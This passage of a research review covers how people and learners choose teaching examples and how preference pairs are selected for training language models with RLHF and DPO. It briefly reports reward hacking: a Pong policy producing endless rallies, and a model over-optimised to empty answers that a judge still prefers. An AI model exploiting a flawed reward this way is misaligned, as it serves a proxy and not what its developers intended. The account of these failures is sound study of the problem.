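Cakmak and Thomaz (2014, *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*) confirmed this pattern in an online study where 160 people taught rules about cartoon faces with 8 or 16 features. Without advice, 17 of 80 people conveyed the exact rule, one of them with the fewest possible examples. With step-by-step instructions, 41 of 80 conveyed it, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples. Most people with instructions reported no difficulty, so some must have failed without noticing. Those who did report difficulty attributed it to the negative examples. One found it "a little hard to remember" which features they had already switched.

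Cakmak and Thomaz blame limited memory and attention, and suggest an interface that keeps earlier examples in view. In Mirenzi and Admoni's 101-person study, showing teachers the robot's current beliefs helped with a related problem.

Looser advice is easier to apply to new problems. Another 40 people were advised to vary their positive examples and make their negative ones near misses before they taught face rules. They did better than people without advice but worse than those with step-by-step instructions, because the advice didn't specify how many examples to give. Similar advice also helped people who taught a program to recognise a hand-drawn letter alpha, and the program's final accuracy was also higher.

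*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) found a similar result when people taught with demonstrations. Eighty people each taught a robot its priorities for crossing a map, for example that dark ground uses ten times as much battery power as light ground. They chose only where each route started, and the program filled in the best route from there, so nobody could demonstrate a mistake. Five of the 40 people who received no advice chose one of the best possible sets of routes for teaching, compared with 17 of the 40 who read that a route is informative when the alternatives are almost as good.

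Even with this advice, the average teacher was far from the best. In the battery task, people without advice failed to rule out 54% of the possible weights and people with advice failed to rule out 30%, compared with 0.06% for the best single route. The advice made a statistically clear improvement in only one of the four tasks. Some people assumed that the longest route would teach the most, and others started right next to the goal. "Best" here is defined by the volume measure that Brown and Niekum later found could stop too soon.

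All these participants except those with the photos learned the target from the experimenters, so the results probably overstate how well people teach. Someone teaching their own half-formed preferences has to work out the target while keeping track of the examples.

### Two taught examples, then questions

Keeping track is something a computer does well. In their 2011 experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz therefore had people give only the two positive examples and left the rest to the learner. They compared four groups of ten people:

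- One group taught without advice.
- One group followed the full strategy.
- One group could press a button marked "Any questions?" whenever they liked, which made the learner ask about an example of its choice.
- One group gave two positive examples that differed in every irrelevant feature, then pressed the button and answered the learner's questions.

Cakmak and Thomaz scored each example by how much it improved the learner relative to the best example available at that point, so a perfect choice scored 1 and a redundant one scored 0. The group that combined taught examples with questions averaged close to 1, significantly higher than any other group. Everyone in that group taught the learner the exact rule, because they kept prompting the learner for questions until it had none left.

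The combination works because, after the two positive examples, the learner's best questions are the same as the rest of the best teaching sequence. The learner changes one remaining feature at a time and keeps track of every feature it has tried. The person shows it which features don't matter, which it would need many questions to find out.

This division of labour may not carry over fully to preference pairs. The nearest equivalent of the second house is a pair of layouts that differ in everything the diner doesn't care about. The truthful label for that pair is "about equal", but a learner can't use that label if it accepts only "A is better" or "B is better".

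Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, tested the same idea in a larger trial with simpler rules, recruiting 481 people to teach a robot which car prices to accept. Some taught an upper limit, for which two examples are enough, and others taught a range, for which four are enough. In the mixed condition, people could give at most that many examples, and the learner then asked questions until no uncertainty remained. The table covers participants who received no training in how to teach.

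| Who picks the prices | Upper limit | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | 14 labels | 26 labels |
| The person | 15 of 38 people stopped too early | 22 of 37 people stopped too early |
| The person first, then the learner | 6.6 labels on average | 13.1 labels on average |

The mixed method also sets a maximum on the number of labels needed when the person teaches poorly. Even if none of the person's examples help, the learner only has to ask its usual questions afterward, for a total of at most 16 labels for the limit and 30 for the range. There was no such maximum when the person chose every example. Some people stopped before the robot could identify the range, while others added a typical price from the middle because they thought the robot needed one. A short lesson in how the robot learns increased the share of people who gave a minimal set of examples, especially if it explained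 the reasons step by step.

The teachers' advantage largely disappears when measured in time. In the range task, people answered the learner's questions at 17.3 labels a minute but came up with only 2.8 of their own examples a minute. Sessions lasted about a minute either way, and more than half of the people who chose their own examples stopped before finishing the task. Choosing made people slightly more careful, and they mislabelled 2.2% of the prices they picked themselves, compared with 4% of those the learner picked. Suh and colleagues excluded everyone who mislabelled a price from their comparison of the methods, so their label counts describe only teachers who made no errors.

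A learner that takes turns with a person also has to decide when to ask. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, compared robots that asked a question every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when invited. In a 2011 summary of that work, Cakmak and Thomaz reported that people often found constant questions annoying and lost track of what the robot had learned. People preferred to decide when the robot could ask. Robots that shared the initiative learned as much as the one that asked every turn.

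### Questions written by a language model

A language model can write its own questions instead of picking items from a pool, which might help people with preferences they can't easily put into words. Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Their 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences about one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. Some wrote a paragraph that served as GPT-4's instructions. Others judged cases GPT-4 made up, or answered its yes-or-no questions or its open questions. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles, chosen either at random or to cover a wide variety of topics.

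GPT-4 then estimated how likely each person was to say yes to a set of new cases, and Li and colleagues measured how quickly its estimates improved as it received more information. Its yes-or-no questions worked better than the written paragraphs in all three subjects, although the trial was too small to be sure of the advantage for the stolen bread. For articles, answers to GPT-4's questions were more useful than labels on existing articles. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. Those who answered questions judged the new cases much as the paragraph writers did, so the questions don't seem to have changed their minds.

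GPT-4 was told to ask something informative and easy to answer, and it didn't calculate its uncertainty or the expected gain from a question. Part of its advantage over labelling probably came from letting people reply in as much detail as they liked. The limit of one bit per question applies only when there are two possible answers, and a reply such as "I try to avoid politics" covers thousands of articles. But people's general statements about themselves can be wrong, as the email rules showed. A question about a concrete case, such as an address ending in .edu, can reveal the mistake.

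### Taking an ordinary choice for a lesson

When a person picks an example in order to teach, the choice itself carries information. Suppose someone shows the table-laying robot two layouts that differ only in the position of the cup. If the robot assumes the person chose this pair to teach it, it may infer that the cup matters most to them. It would have no basis for that inference if the pair came up by chance.

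Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is teaching or just acting. In their example, a robot may use the pavement and has to infer whether it may also walk on the grass, starting with equal odds. It watches a person stay on the pavement. Someone who is just walking would take the pavement half the time if the grass were allowed, and always if it weren't, so a robot that reads the choice literally still assigns a one-in-three probability to the grass being allowed. A deliberate teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. A robot that expects teaching therefore concludes that the grass is off limits, but its certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking.

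Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less harmful than the opposite one, in any task where the person and the robot share the same goal. They rank the four combinations from best to worst:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot reads the choice literally.
3. The person acts normally, and the robot reads the choice literally.
4. The person acts normally, and the robot expects teaching.

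The proof has three steps. When the person teaches, a robot that expects teaching responds optimally, so it does at least as well as a literal one. With a literal robot, teaching does at least as well as acting normally, because the proof assumes that the person's attempts to teach don't backfire. When the person acts normally, the literal robot responds optimally, so it does at least as well as one that expects teaching. These steps allow neighbouring combinations to tie but not to switch order.

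Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on data from 60 people who had crossed grids of coloured tiles, some of which carried point penalties. Half had acted only for themselves, and the other half knew that a learner would see their route. As expected, the literal robot was better at working out the penalties from the routes of people who acted for themselves. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, although that difference could be due to chance.

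One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does so as the model predicts. The model of a deliberate teacher fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations with that mix of people, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the robot that expected teaching would still have been ahead of the literal robot. People must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways.

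Giving the robot a more realistic model, in which people mix teaching with ordinary behaviour, didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse conclusions about what they want. Peltola and colleagues had more success with a word-search system that learned which kind of teacher it had, possibly because it could observe a long series of answers from each person.

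Standard reward-model training treats examples literally, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses the label on a pair but not who picked the pair or why. It therefore misses any information in a good teacher's choice of pairs, but it avoids the more harmful mistake of inferring meaning from choices that weren't made to teach.

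## Learner-chosen comparisons in language-model training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a learner benefits from choosing its own comparisons. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and requested labels for those on which its three reward models disagreed most. For comparison, they trained the same system on random pairs, with 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The labels came from each task's true reward, so none were wrong. In some tasks, the chosen pairs produced a worse policy than random ones. Christiano and colleagues called disagreement a crude approximation and left the search for a better rule to later work.

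Collecting every label at the start of training did more obvious harm. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only from early play and captured only part of the true reward. Labeling fresh clips from the current policy helps prevent this, however the learner chooses which pairs to compare. So if a trial introduces fresh answers and a new selection rule together, we can't tell what the rule contributed.

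Later trials in simulated control found modest benefits from letting the learner choose which pairs to compare. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), a simulated running robot that started with 50 random labels scored 41.6 when further pairs were chosen by disagreement among reward models and 34.2 when they were random. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 starting labels, probably because 25 are too few to make the models' disagreement informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selecting more pairs. *LEMUR* (2026) also reports a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs. Random pairs achieved most of the possible reward, and the length of the clips mattered more than which clips the learner picked.

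Using fewer labels would also have saved little money in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger reduction in the number of labels needed in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and measured how often its answers beat those of the same model before RLHF. Their method matched the result of ordinary offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000.

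For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Each of the reward model's 100 small scoring heads predicts the winner of every pair, and the system requests a label for the pair on which the heads' predicted probabilities vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

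The tenfold figure comes from comparing this method with a baseline that differs from it in several ways besides how pairs are chosen. A third version, which trained online but picked pairs at random, helps to separate the effect of choosing pairs from the effects of the other differences.

| | Offline baseline | Online, random pairs | Online, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the answers | the starting model | the current policy | the current policy |
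| When the models update | after all the labels | after every 64 labels | after every 64 labels |
| Affirmative nudge | no | yes | yes |
| Which pair gets a label | two random answers | two random answers out of 16 | the most disputed pair out of 16 |

The affirmative nudge is a small constant that the system adds to the policy's training signal. Otherwise, the signal for an answer is the predicted chance that the answer beats its rival, minus one half, so an answer that will probably lose gets a negative signal. Without the nudge, online training improved the model for a while and then ruined it.

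The two online versions differ mainly in the choice of pairs. The second also has a slightly larger scoring head, but Asghari and colleagues found that this didn't help the other versions. Their learning curves show better performance with chosen pairs, but they give a label ratio only for the comparison with the offline baseline. They also report that online training with random pairs did much better than the baseline, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. For example, if random pairs had needed 60,000 labels to reach the same level, choosing pairs would have reduced the number of labels by a factor of three.

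Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, which is an extrapolation. They fitted this curve to the results of each method:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants estimated separately for each method. With a million chosen labels, the projected win rate equals that of the offline method with a billion. A billion is 5,000 times as many labels as the largest run in the experiment used. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The tenfold saving was measured, so it is much better evidence than the projection.

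### Random pairs as a strong rival

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of a weak baseline by comparing two learners that were both trained online with DPO, on candidate answers generated by the current policy. One learner drew pairs at random. The other first picked the prompts for which the policy's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward.

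Oh and colleagues tried this on four models with up to seven billion parameters and on three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to GPT-5. In each setting, the same judge labelled the training pairs and compared the trained model's answers with those from before DPO. They also used seven standard benchmarks to check whether the model had lost general ability. Each result is an average over three runs.

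Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. The table gives five combinations that cover the range of outcomes.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, chosen pairs | Change in benchmark accuracy, random | Change in benchmark accuracy, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
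| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The clearest benefit Oh and colleagues found was stability in Gemma-2B, a fragile model. Training it for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while training on learner-chosen pairs hardly changed its accuracy. The spread of the 9.6-point result is consistent with one of three runs losing about 28 points while the other two barely changed.

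Even the evidence that choosing pairs makes training more stable is weak. When Gemma-2B learned to follow instructions with Skywork as the judge, both learners lost more than nine points on average. In the last row of the table, only the learner with chosen pairs collapsed. With three runs per setting, one bad run can change which method looks more stable.

The collapses also show that win rates can mislead. In one harmlessness run, a clear case of over-optimisation, Gemma-2B's answers were about 206 characters long at first, but after 500 steps all 16 sampled answers were empty. The judge still preferred the model's output more than 70% of the time.

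Choosing pairs also made training slower. One cycle of collecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with chosen pairs, about 20 times as long as the nine seconds with random ones. Much of the extra time is specific to this rule, which requires measuring the policy's uncertainty across many extra answers. Oh and colleagues tested no other selection rule and no model above seven billion parameters, so their result is evidence only against using this rule in small models.

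### Nine rules on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues compared many more rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They used about 60,000 prompts, each with a pool of 30 answers. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model. They evaluated the policies on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality, and the reward models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model ranks the better answer first.

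In the table, the quality gap is the average difference between the preferred and the rejected answer on the judge's 1-to-5 scale. The last two columns give the gain over the untrained model on a 0-to-1 scale.

| How the rule picks a pair | Quality gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four random answers against another of the four | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
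| Best against worst, after judging all 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Fixed small model against fixed large model | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely winner against its strongest challenger | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
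| Largest gap that still seems possible | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The three rules from the bandit literature (fifth, sixth and seventh in the table) all did worse than random selection for DPO. Two of them found excellent answers, as intended, but then compared these with each other, and the policy learned little from the difference. The other, which seeks the most uncertain outcome, favoured small, erratic models, so even its preferred answers scored only 3.7 on average.

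Melikidze and colleagues designed the last two rules to select pairs with large gaps in quality. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either rule, DPO produced better policies than it did with all 60,000 pairs from random selection or the bandit rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

The rule that pairs a small model with a large one gave the best result for DPO and by far the worst for reward modelling. It always used the same two Qwen 3 models, and Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward-modelling result to this lack of variety. A reward model might learn to recognise the larger model's style, which would help little in judging answers from other sources.

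When the experiment was repeated over five random seeds, the two gap-seeking rules averaged +0.114 and +0.101 for DPO, still more than twice the gain from random selection. For reward models, they averaged +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the +0.278 from random selection's single run, so their apparent advantage in reward modelling may have been luck.

The advantage for DPO also held on three other sets of prompts, each with up to 272,000. On all four sets, both rules produced gains about two to three times as large as those from random selection.

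### Near-ties and large gaps

The results for uncertain pairs make more sense once we separate what a label does for a reward model from what it does for a policy. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability q. At the start of DPO, a label for A makes A more likely and B less likely, and a label for B does the reverse with equal strength. Averaged over many labels, the push towards A is proportional to

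q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is 0.9 for a clear case (q = 95%) and 0.1 for a near-tie (q = 55%). The clear case pushes the policy nine times as hard because most of the labels on a near-tie cancel out. For a reward model, the information a pair gives about the scores is proportional to q(1 − q), which is about 0.05 for the clear case and 0.25 for the near-tie. If the answers in both pairs differ equally in their features, the near-tie is about five times as informative.

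The Google DeepMind system can use both kinds of pair because it has a separate reward model. A simulator, standing in for people, labels the disputed pairs. The reward model then ranks all 16 answers to a prompt, and the policy trains mostly on pairs with a high-ranked and a low-ranked answer. DPO has no separate reward model, so each labelled pair has to train the policy directly. This may be the main reason choosing pairs by uncertainty helped Asghari and colleagues but did so badly with DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

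It also bears on a question that Zhao and Jun left open, whether choosing close calls to label improves the final language model. There is good reason to think it doesn't with DPO.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the choice of prompts. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates, for every pair of answers, the probability that one would be preferred to the other. The prompt's preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from 50%. It is zero if every pair is a tie and at most 0.25. A model asked whether it is an AI assistant will give much the same answer every time, so the variance is low. If asked how to hack a computer, it may refuse or comply, and a judge will strongly prefer one over the other, so the variance is higher.

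They prove a ceiling on how far a prompt can move the policy in one step of DPO:

size of the gradient ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3)

where C depends on the model and the length of the answers. Cutting the variance to an eighth halves the ceiling. However, the theorem uses the preferences that the policy itself implies, and these all start at 50% because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Taken literally, the ceiling is then zero for every prompt, yet DPO does learn from its first step when an outside judge supplies the labels. The argument about cancelling labels doesn't have this problem and leads to the same advice.

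In the experiments, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on a random half, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points in length-corrected win rate across two models and two datasets. Selecting prompts by variance also worked better than selecting them by the largest gap between any two answers, by one to two points in uncorrected win rate. One exceptionally bad answer is enough to create a large gap, while high variance requires clear preferences across many of the pairs.

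In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on the top tenth of the prompts produced a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.5% at best for the full dataset. This comparison doesn't include a random tenth, so it's hard to say how much of the result comes from the selection and how much from the full dataset containing more prompts than the model needed.

A learner can also waste comparisons on pairs that don't resolve its uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies methods that treat uncertain answers as promising. In its example, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The learner's first comparison misses the good answer with probability 4/9. When that happens, the learner is unsure how the two bad answers compare with the good one, so it keeps sampling them. But it compares them with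 each other, which can't reveal that both are worse than the good answer.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays clearly worse than the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by β. If that ratio is ten, the learner can be stuck for about 11,000 rounds. Comparing each new answer with one from a fixed reference model doesn't prevent this, because a poor reference answer loses almost every time and its losses provide little information. They instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the answers used for comparison improve during training. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, though only in a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

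### The pool and the baseline

The quality of the pool limits how much selection can help. Oh and colleagues suggest that on-policy answers already make a rich pool, so almost any pair is relevant to what the policy needs to learn next. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the Pong example, where fresh clips mattered a great deal.

The pool in *ActiveUltraFeedback* was very different, with 30 models ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters and answers ranging from excellent to useless. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, their rule for pairing the likely best answer with the likely worst did much worse. Using the five largest and five smallest models worked nearly as well as using all 30. A rule based on large gaps in quality evidently needs some bad answers in the pool.

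Oh and colleagues' learner also chose answers with large gaps between them, but the answers all came from a single model, and it measured the gaps using that model's implied reward. It probably had smaller gaps to choose from and a less reliable way to identify them. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

A rich pool of answers doesn't help if the good ones are missing. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that sampling from the current policy is inefficient when the best answers almost never appear by chance. Their method records which kinds of answer past comparisons have covered and rewards the policy for trying others. They report consistent gains over earlier methods. Unlike the other trials, which only choose among existing answers, this method changes which answers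 the policy writes.

How much selection appears to help also depends on how well the training method works with random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO.

| Training method | Random pairs | Likely best against likely worst | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.127 | 0.081 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.158 | 0.035 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.181 | 0.015 |

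With SimPO, the difference between selected and random pairs is no larger than the typical variation between training runs. Random pairs needed a large dataset to do this well, so selecting pairs still saves labels when the labelling budget is small. But a developer with 60,000 labelled pairs might gain more from switching from DPO to SimPO than from selecting better pairs, because random pairs with SimPO beat every selection rule with DPO.

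### Labels from models instead of people

People did not label the learner-chosen pairs in any of these language-model trials. Asghari and colleagues instead used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from human feedback. They sampled its choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, so its mistakes followed exactly the pattern the learner assumed. The same reward model then scored the final answers. The experiment measures how fast a language model can learn the reward model's preferences, and people's preferences may be less orderly.

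Melikidze and colleagues used a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters as their judge. It agreed with the human ratings in a benchmark 62.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues say the UltraFeedback labels in their one-tenth experiment came from humans, but Melikidze and colleagues list UltraFeedback among the datasets that use language models as judges.

Rules that select pairs with large gaps seem more likely than the others to work with human raters, because people find clear cases easier to label. Rules that select disputed pairs would lead to more rating errors than they did in these trials. No method fitted the labels well in Zhou and Biyik's experiment with crowd workers, which is a reason for caution about both.

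The source of the labels also determines whether choosing pairs saves money. Melikidze and colleagues spent about 600 GPU hours writing all the candidate answers, another 600 judging them, and 32 selecting pairs. At these rates, writing and labelling 60,000 random pairs would take about 80 GPU hours, since each prompt needs only two answers and two judgements. Choosing 10,000 pairs from pools of 30 answers would take about 110, mostly to write answers that nobody labels. The chosen pairs produce a better policy, but they don't save compute when a language model does the labelling. With human raters, labelling 10,000 chosen pairs instead of 60,000 random ones would save 50,000 judgements.

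## Curated examples in language-model training

Developers often decide what the examples should show before training starts, without considering the learner's uncertainty. The best-known argument for choosing examples by hand comes from *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023). *LIMA* trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate the answers in 1,000 carefully assembled prompt-answer pairs. The model responded well to a wide range of prompts, and many people concluded that a small hand-picked set is enough.

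LIMA used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Its 1,000 examples contained no comparisons, so the result doesn't show how many preference pairs a model needs. *LIMA* also notes that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort, which makes the method hard to scale up, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky random draw could still produce a weak answer.

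*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text from November, still repeats the claim, comparing LIMA to a student who learns more from a short talk with a teacher than from days with poor materials. The comparison suits a learner that has already learned most of the subject, as LIMA's model had in pretraining.

Later experiments support the emphasis on quality more than the use of few examples. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that imitation improved an eight-billion-parameter model only when the answers came from stronger models, with larger gains from stronger ones. But their best results came from about 265,000 preference pairs in which neither answer was especially good.

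### Learning from two weak answers

The delta learning hypothesis holds that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to an even weaker one, even though imitating the better answer would make the model worse. The teacher needs to know only which answer is better. Geng and colleagues mostly judged this by the size of the model that wrote each answer, similar to the small-against-large rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

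The first test of the idea used bold headings, which are easy to count. Before training, a Llama model with three billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

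Imitation lowered the model's number of headings towards three. The pairs showed only that more headings are better, and the model trained on them ended up turning almost every word into a heading. A teacher who wanted exactly seven headings would presumably need pairs on both sides of that number, such as seven preferred over five and seven preferred over nine.

The main test used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published their training data. Large models wrote the answers in the original preference pairs and GPT-4o scored them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced both answers in each pair with ones from small models, and labelled the answer from the larger of the two as preferred. Writing the new answers took about 6% of the original computation.

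| Preference pairs used for DPO | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The 3B Qwen model itself scores 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to train, and the 1.5B model scores only 45.8. The best small-model pairs therefore did as well as pairs that relied on much stronger models. The recipe also raised the average score of OLMo 2, another open model, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo's own preference data.

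The labels didn't have to be very accurate. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead, the average was 62.9, so the free size rule did as well here as a paid judge.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that the method can work for a simple classifier, and the compass from the table-laying example helps explain how. Suppose the correct weights point due east, a student points 36 degrees north of east, and two teachers point 54 and 72 degrees north of east. On random inputs, a classifier's error rate is its angle from the correct direction divided by 180 degrees, so the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%.

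Imitating either teacher would turn the student further north. A student trained to prefer the better teacher's labels to the weaker one's instead moves along the difference between the two teachers' directions, which points 27 degrees south of east. Both teachers lean north, so subtracting one direction from the other removes most of that shared error. If all three directions have length one, adding the difference once brings the student to about 22 degrees north of east, where it is right 88% of the time. It is best to stop training when the student reaches due east, because much more training would turn it toward 27 degrees south of east, where its accuracy is 85%.

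With many weights, the teachers' errors can point in directions that have nothing to do with the student's. The useful part of the signal is then

(cos a − cos b) × (1 − cos² s)

where a, b and s are the angles of the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. For the example, this is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. Training helps if this exceeds the harm from teacher errors that reinforce the student's own, which becomes unlikely as the number of weights grows. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

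The useful signal shrinks as the student improves. For a student that is right 95% of the time, the signal is about a fourteenth as large, and the same guarantee requires roughly 480,000 weights. Language models have far more weights than that, but they are not simple classifiers, so the proof shows only that the effect is possible.

### Gaps that help and gaps that hurt

Geng and colleagues also trained the Tülu model on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the average quality gap between the two answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's 1-to-5 scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the preferred answers also helped, but only until they were about as good as those of the model being trained.

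The average gap can't be the whole explanation. Random pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* had a gap well above 0.55, yet they helped DPO far less than pairs from one small and one large model. The two studies used different judges, so their scales may not match. Two fixed models may also differ in the same ways from prompt to prompt, which would give the policy a consistent direction to follow.

Two of the 21 pairings, the 72B model over the 32B and the 72B over the 14B, made the Tülu model worse. Both answers became less likely during training, a failure called likelihood displacement. DPO trains the model to increase the ratio between the two probabilities, which it can do while lowering both. If the preferred answer falls to half its reference probability and the rejected one to a tenth, the preferred answer's implied reward is β × log 5 higher, but the model produces that answer half as often.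 Geng and colleagues suspect that this is most harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour.

The size rule can also fail for a particular quality. The 3B Qwen model is better than the 1.5B model on average but easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers). Training on pairs of their responses lowered the Tülu model's score for resisting jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 for the original Tülu pairs. Geng and colleagues think the Tülu model learned the larger model's weakness along with its strengths. That is probably only part of the explanation, because pairs from the two Llama models also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model is harder to jailbreak. The shared prompts may also have contributed.

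### Pairs that are too hard for the model

A curator can also start from a finished dataset and remove pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labelled pairs are too hard for a model of a given size to learn, and that training on them makes the model worse. To measure difficulty, they split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and computed each model's error on the other half. They repeated this with three different splits and averaged the errors for each pair.

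They then trained four models with seven to nine billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs. Including the harder half of the data lowered the win rate by 9.4 points on average. Ordering the easy pairs by difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them, so the benefit in this experiment came mostly from leaving out hard pairs, not from the easy-to-hard ordering used in curricula.

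Hard pairs could simply be mislabelled. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of another dataset, which didn't help. That rules out most of those labels being wrong, but many still could be. For example, if 40% of the reversed labels had originally been wrong, the reversal would have made the other 60% wrong instead.

The better evidence for a limit on what a model can learn comes from models of different sizes. Across three Qwen models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B. These figures are the peaks of curves fitted to noisy results on one dataset of 7,000 pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Models from different families also learned the same pairs early and the same ones late, which suggests that some pairs are hard for every model, perhaps because the two answers are almost equally good.

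This kind of curation doesn't save any labelling, because nobody can compute the error on a pair without its label. It also requires six training runs on half the data, which take about as much computation as three runs on the full dataset.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reply that hard pairs are useful if the model learns from them differently. They define a hard pair as one whose two answers have similar ratings, so finding these pairs takes almost no computation when the dataset already includes ratings. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the other pairs, from the largest rating gap to the smallest. For the hard pairs, it ignores the rejected answer and trains the model to imitate the preferred one.

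Copying the preferred answer seems reasonable when two good answers are nearly tied, because either may be worth copying. It also can't cause likelihood displacement, since it only makes the preferred answer more likely.

The table gives win rates for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Treatment of hard pairs | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
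|---|---|---|
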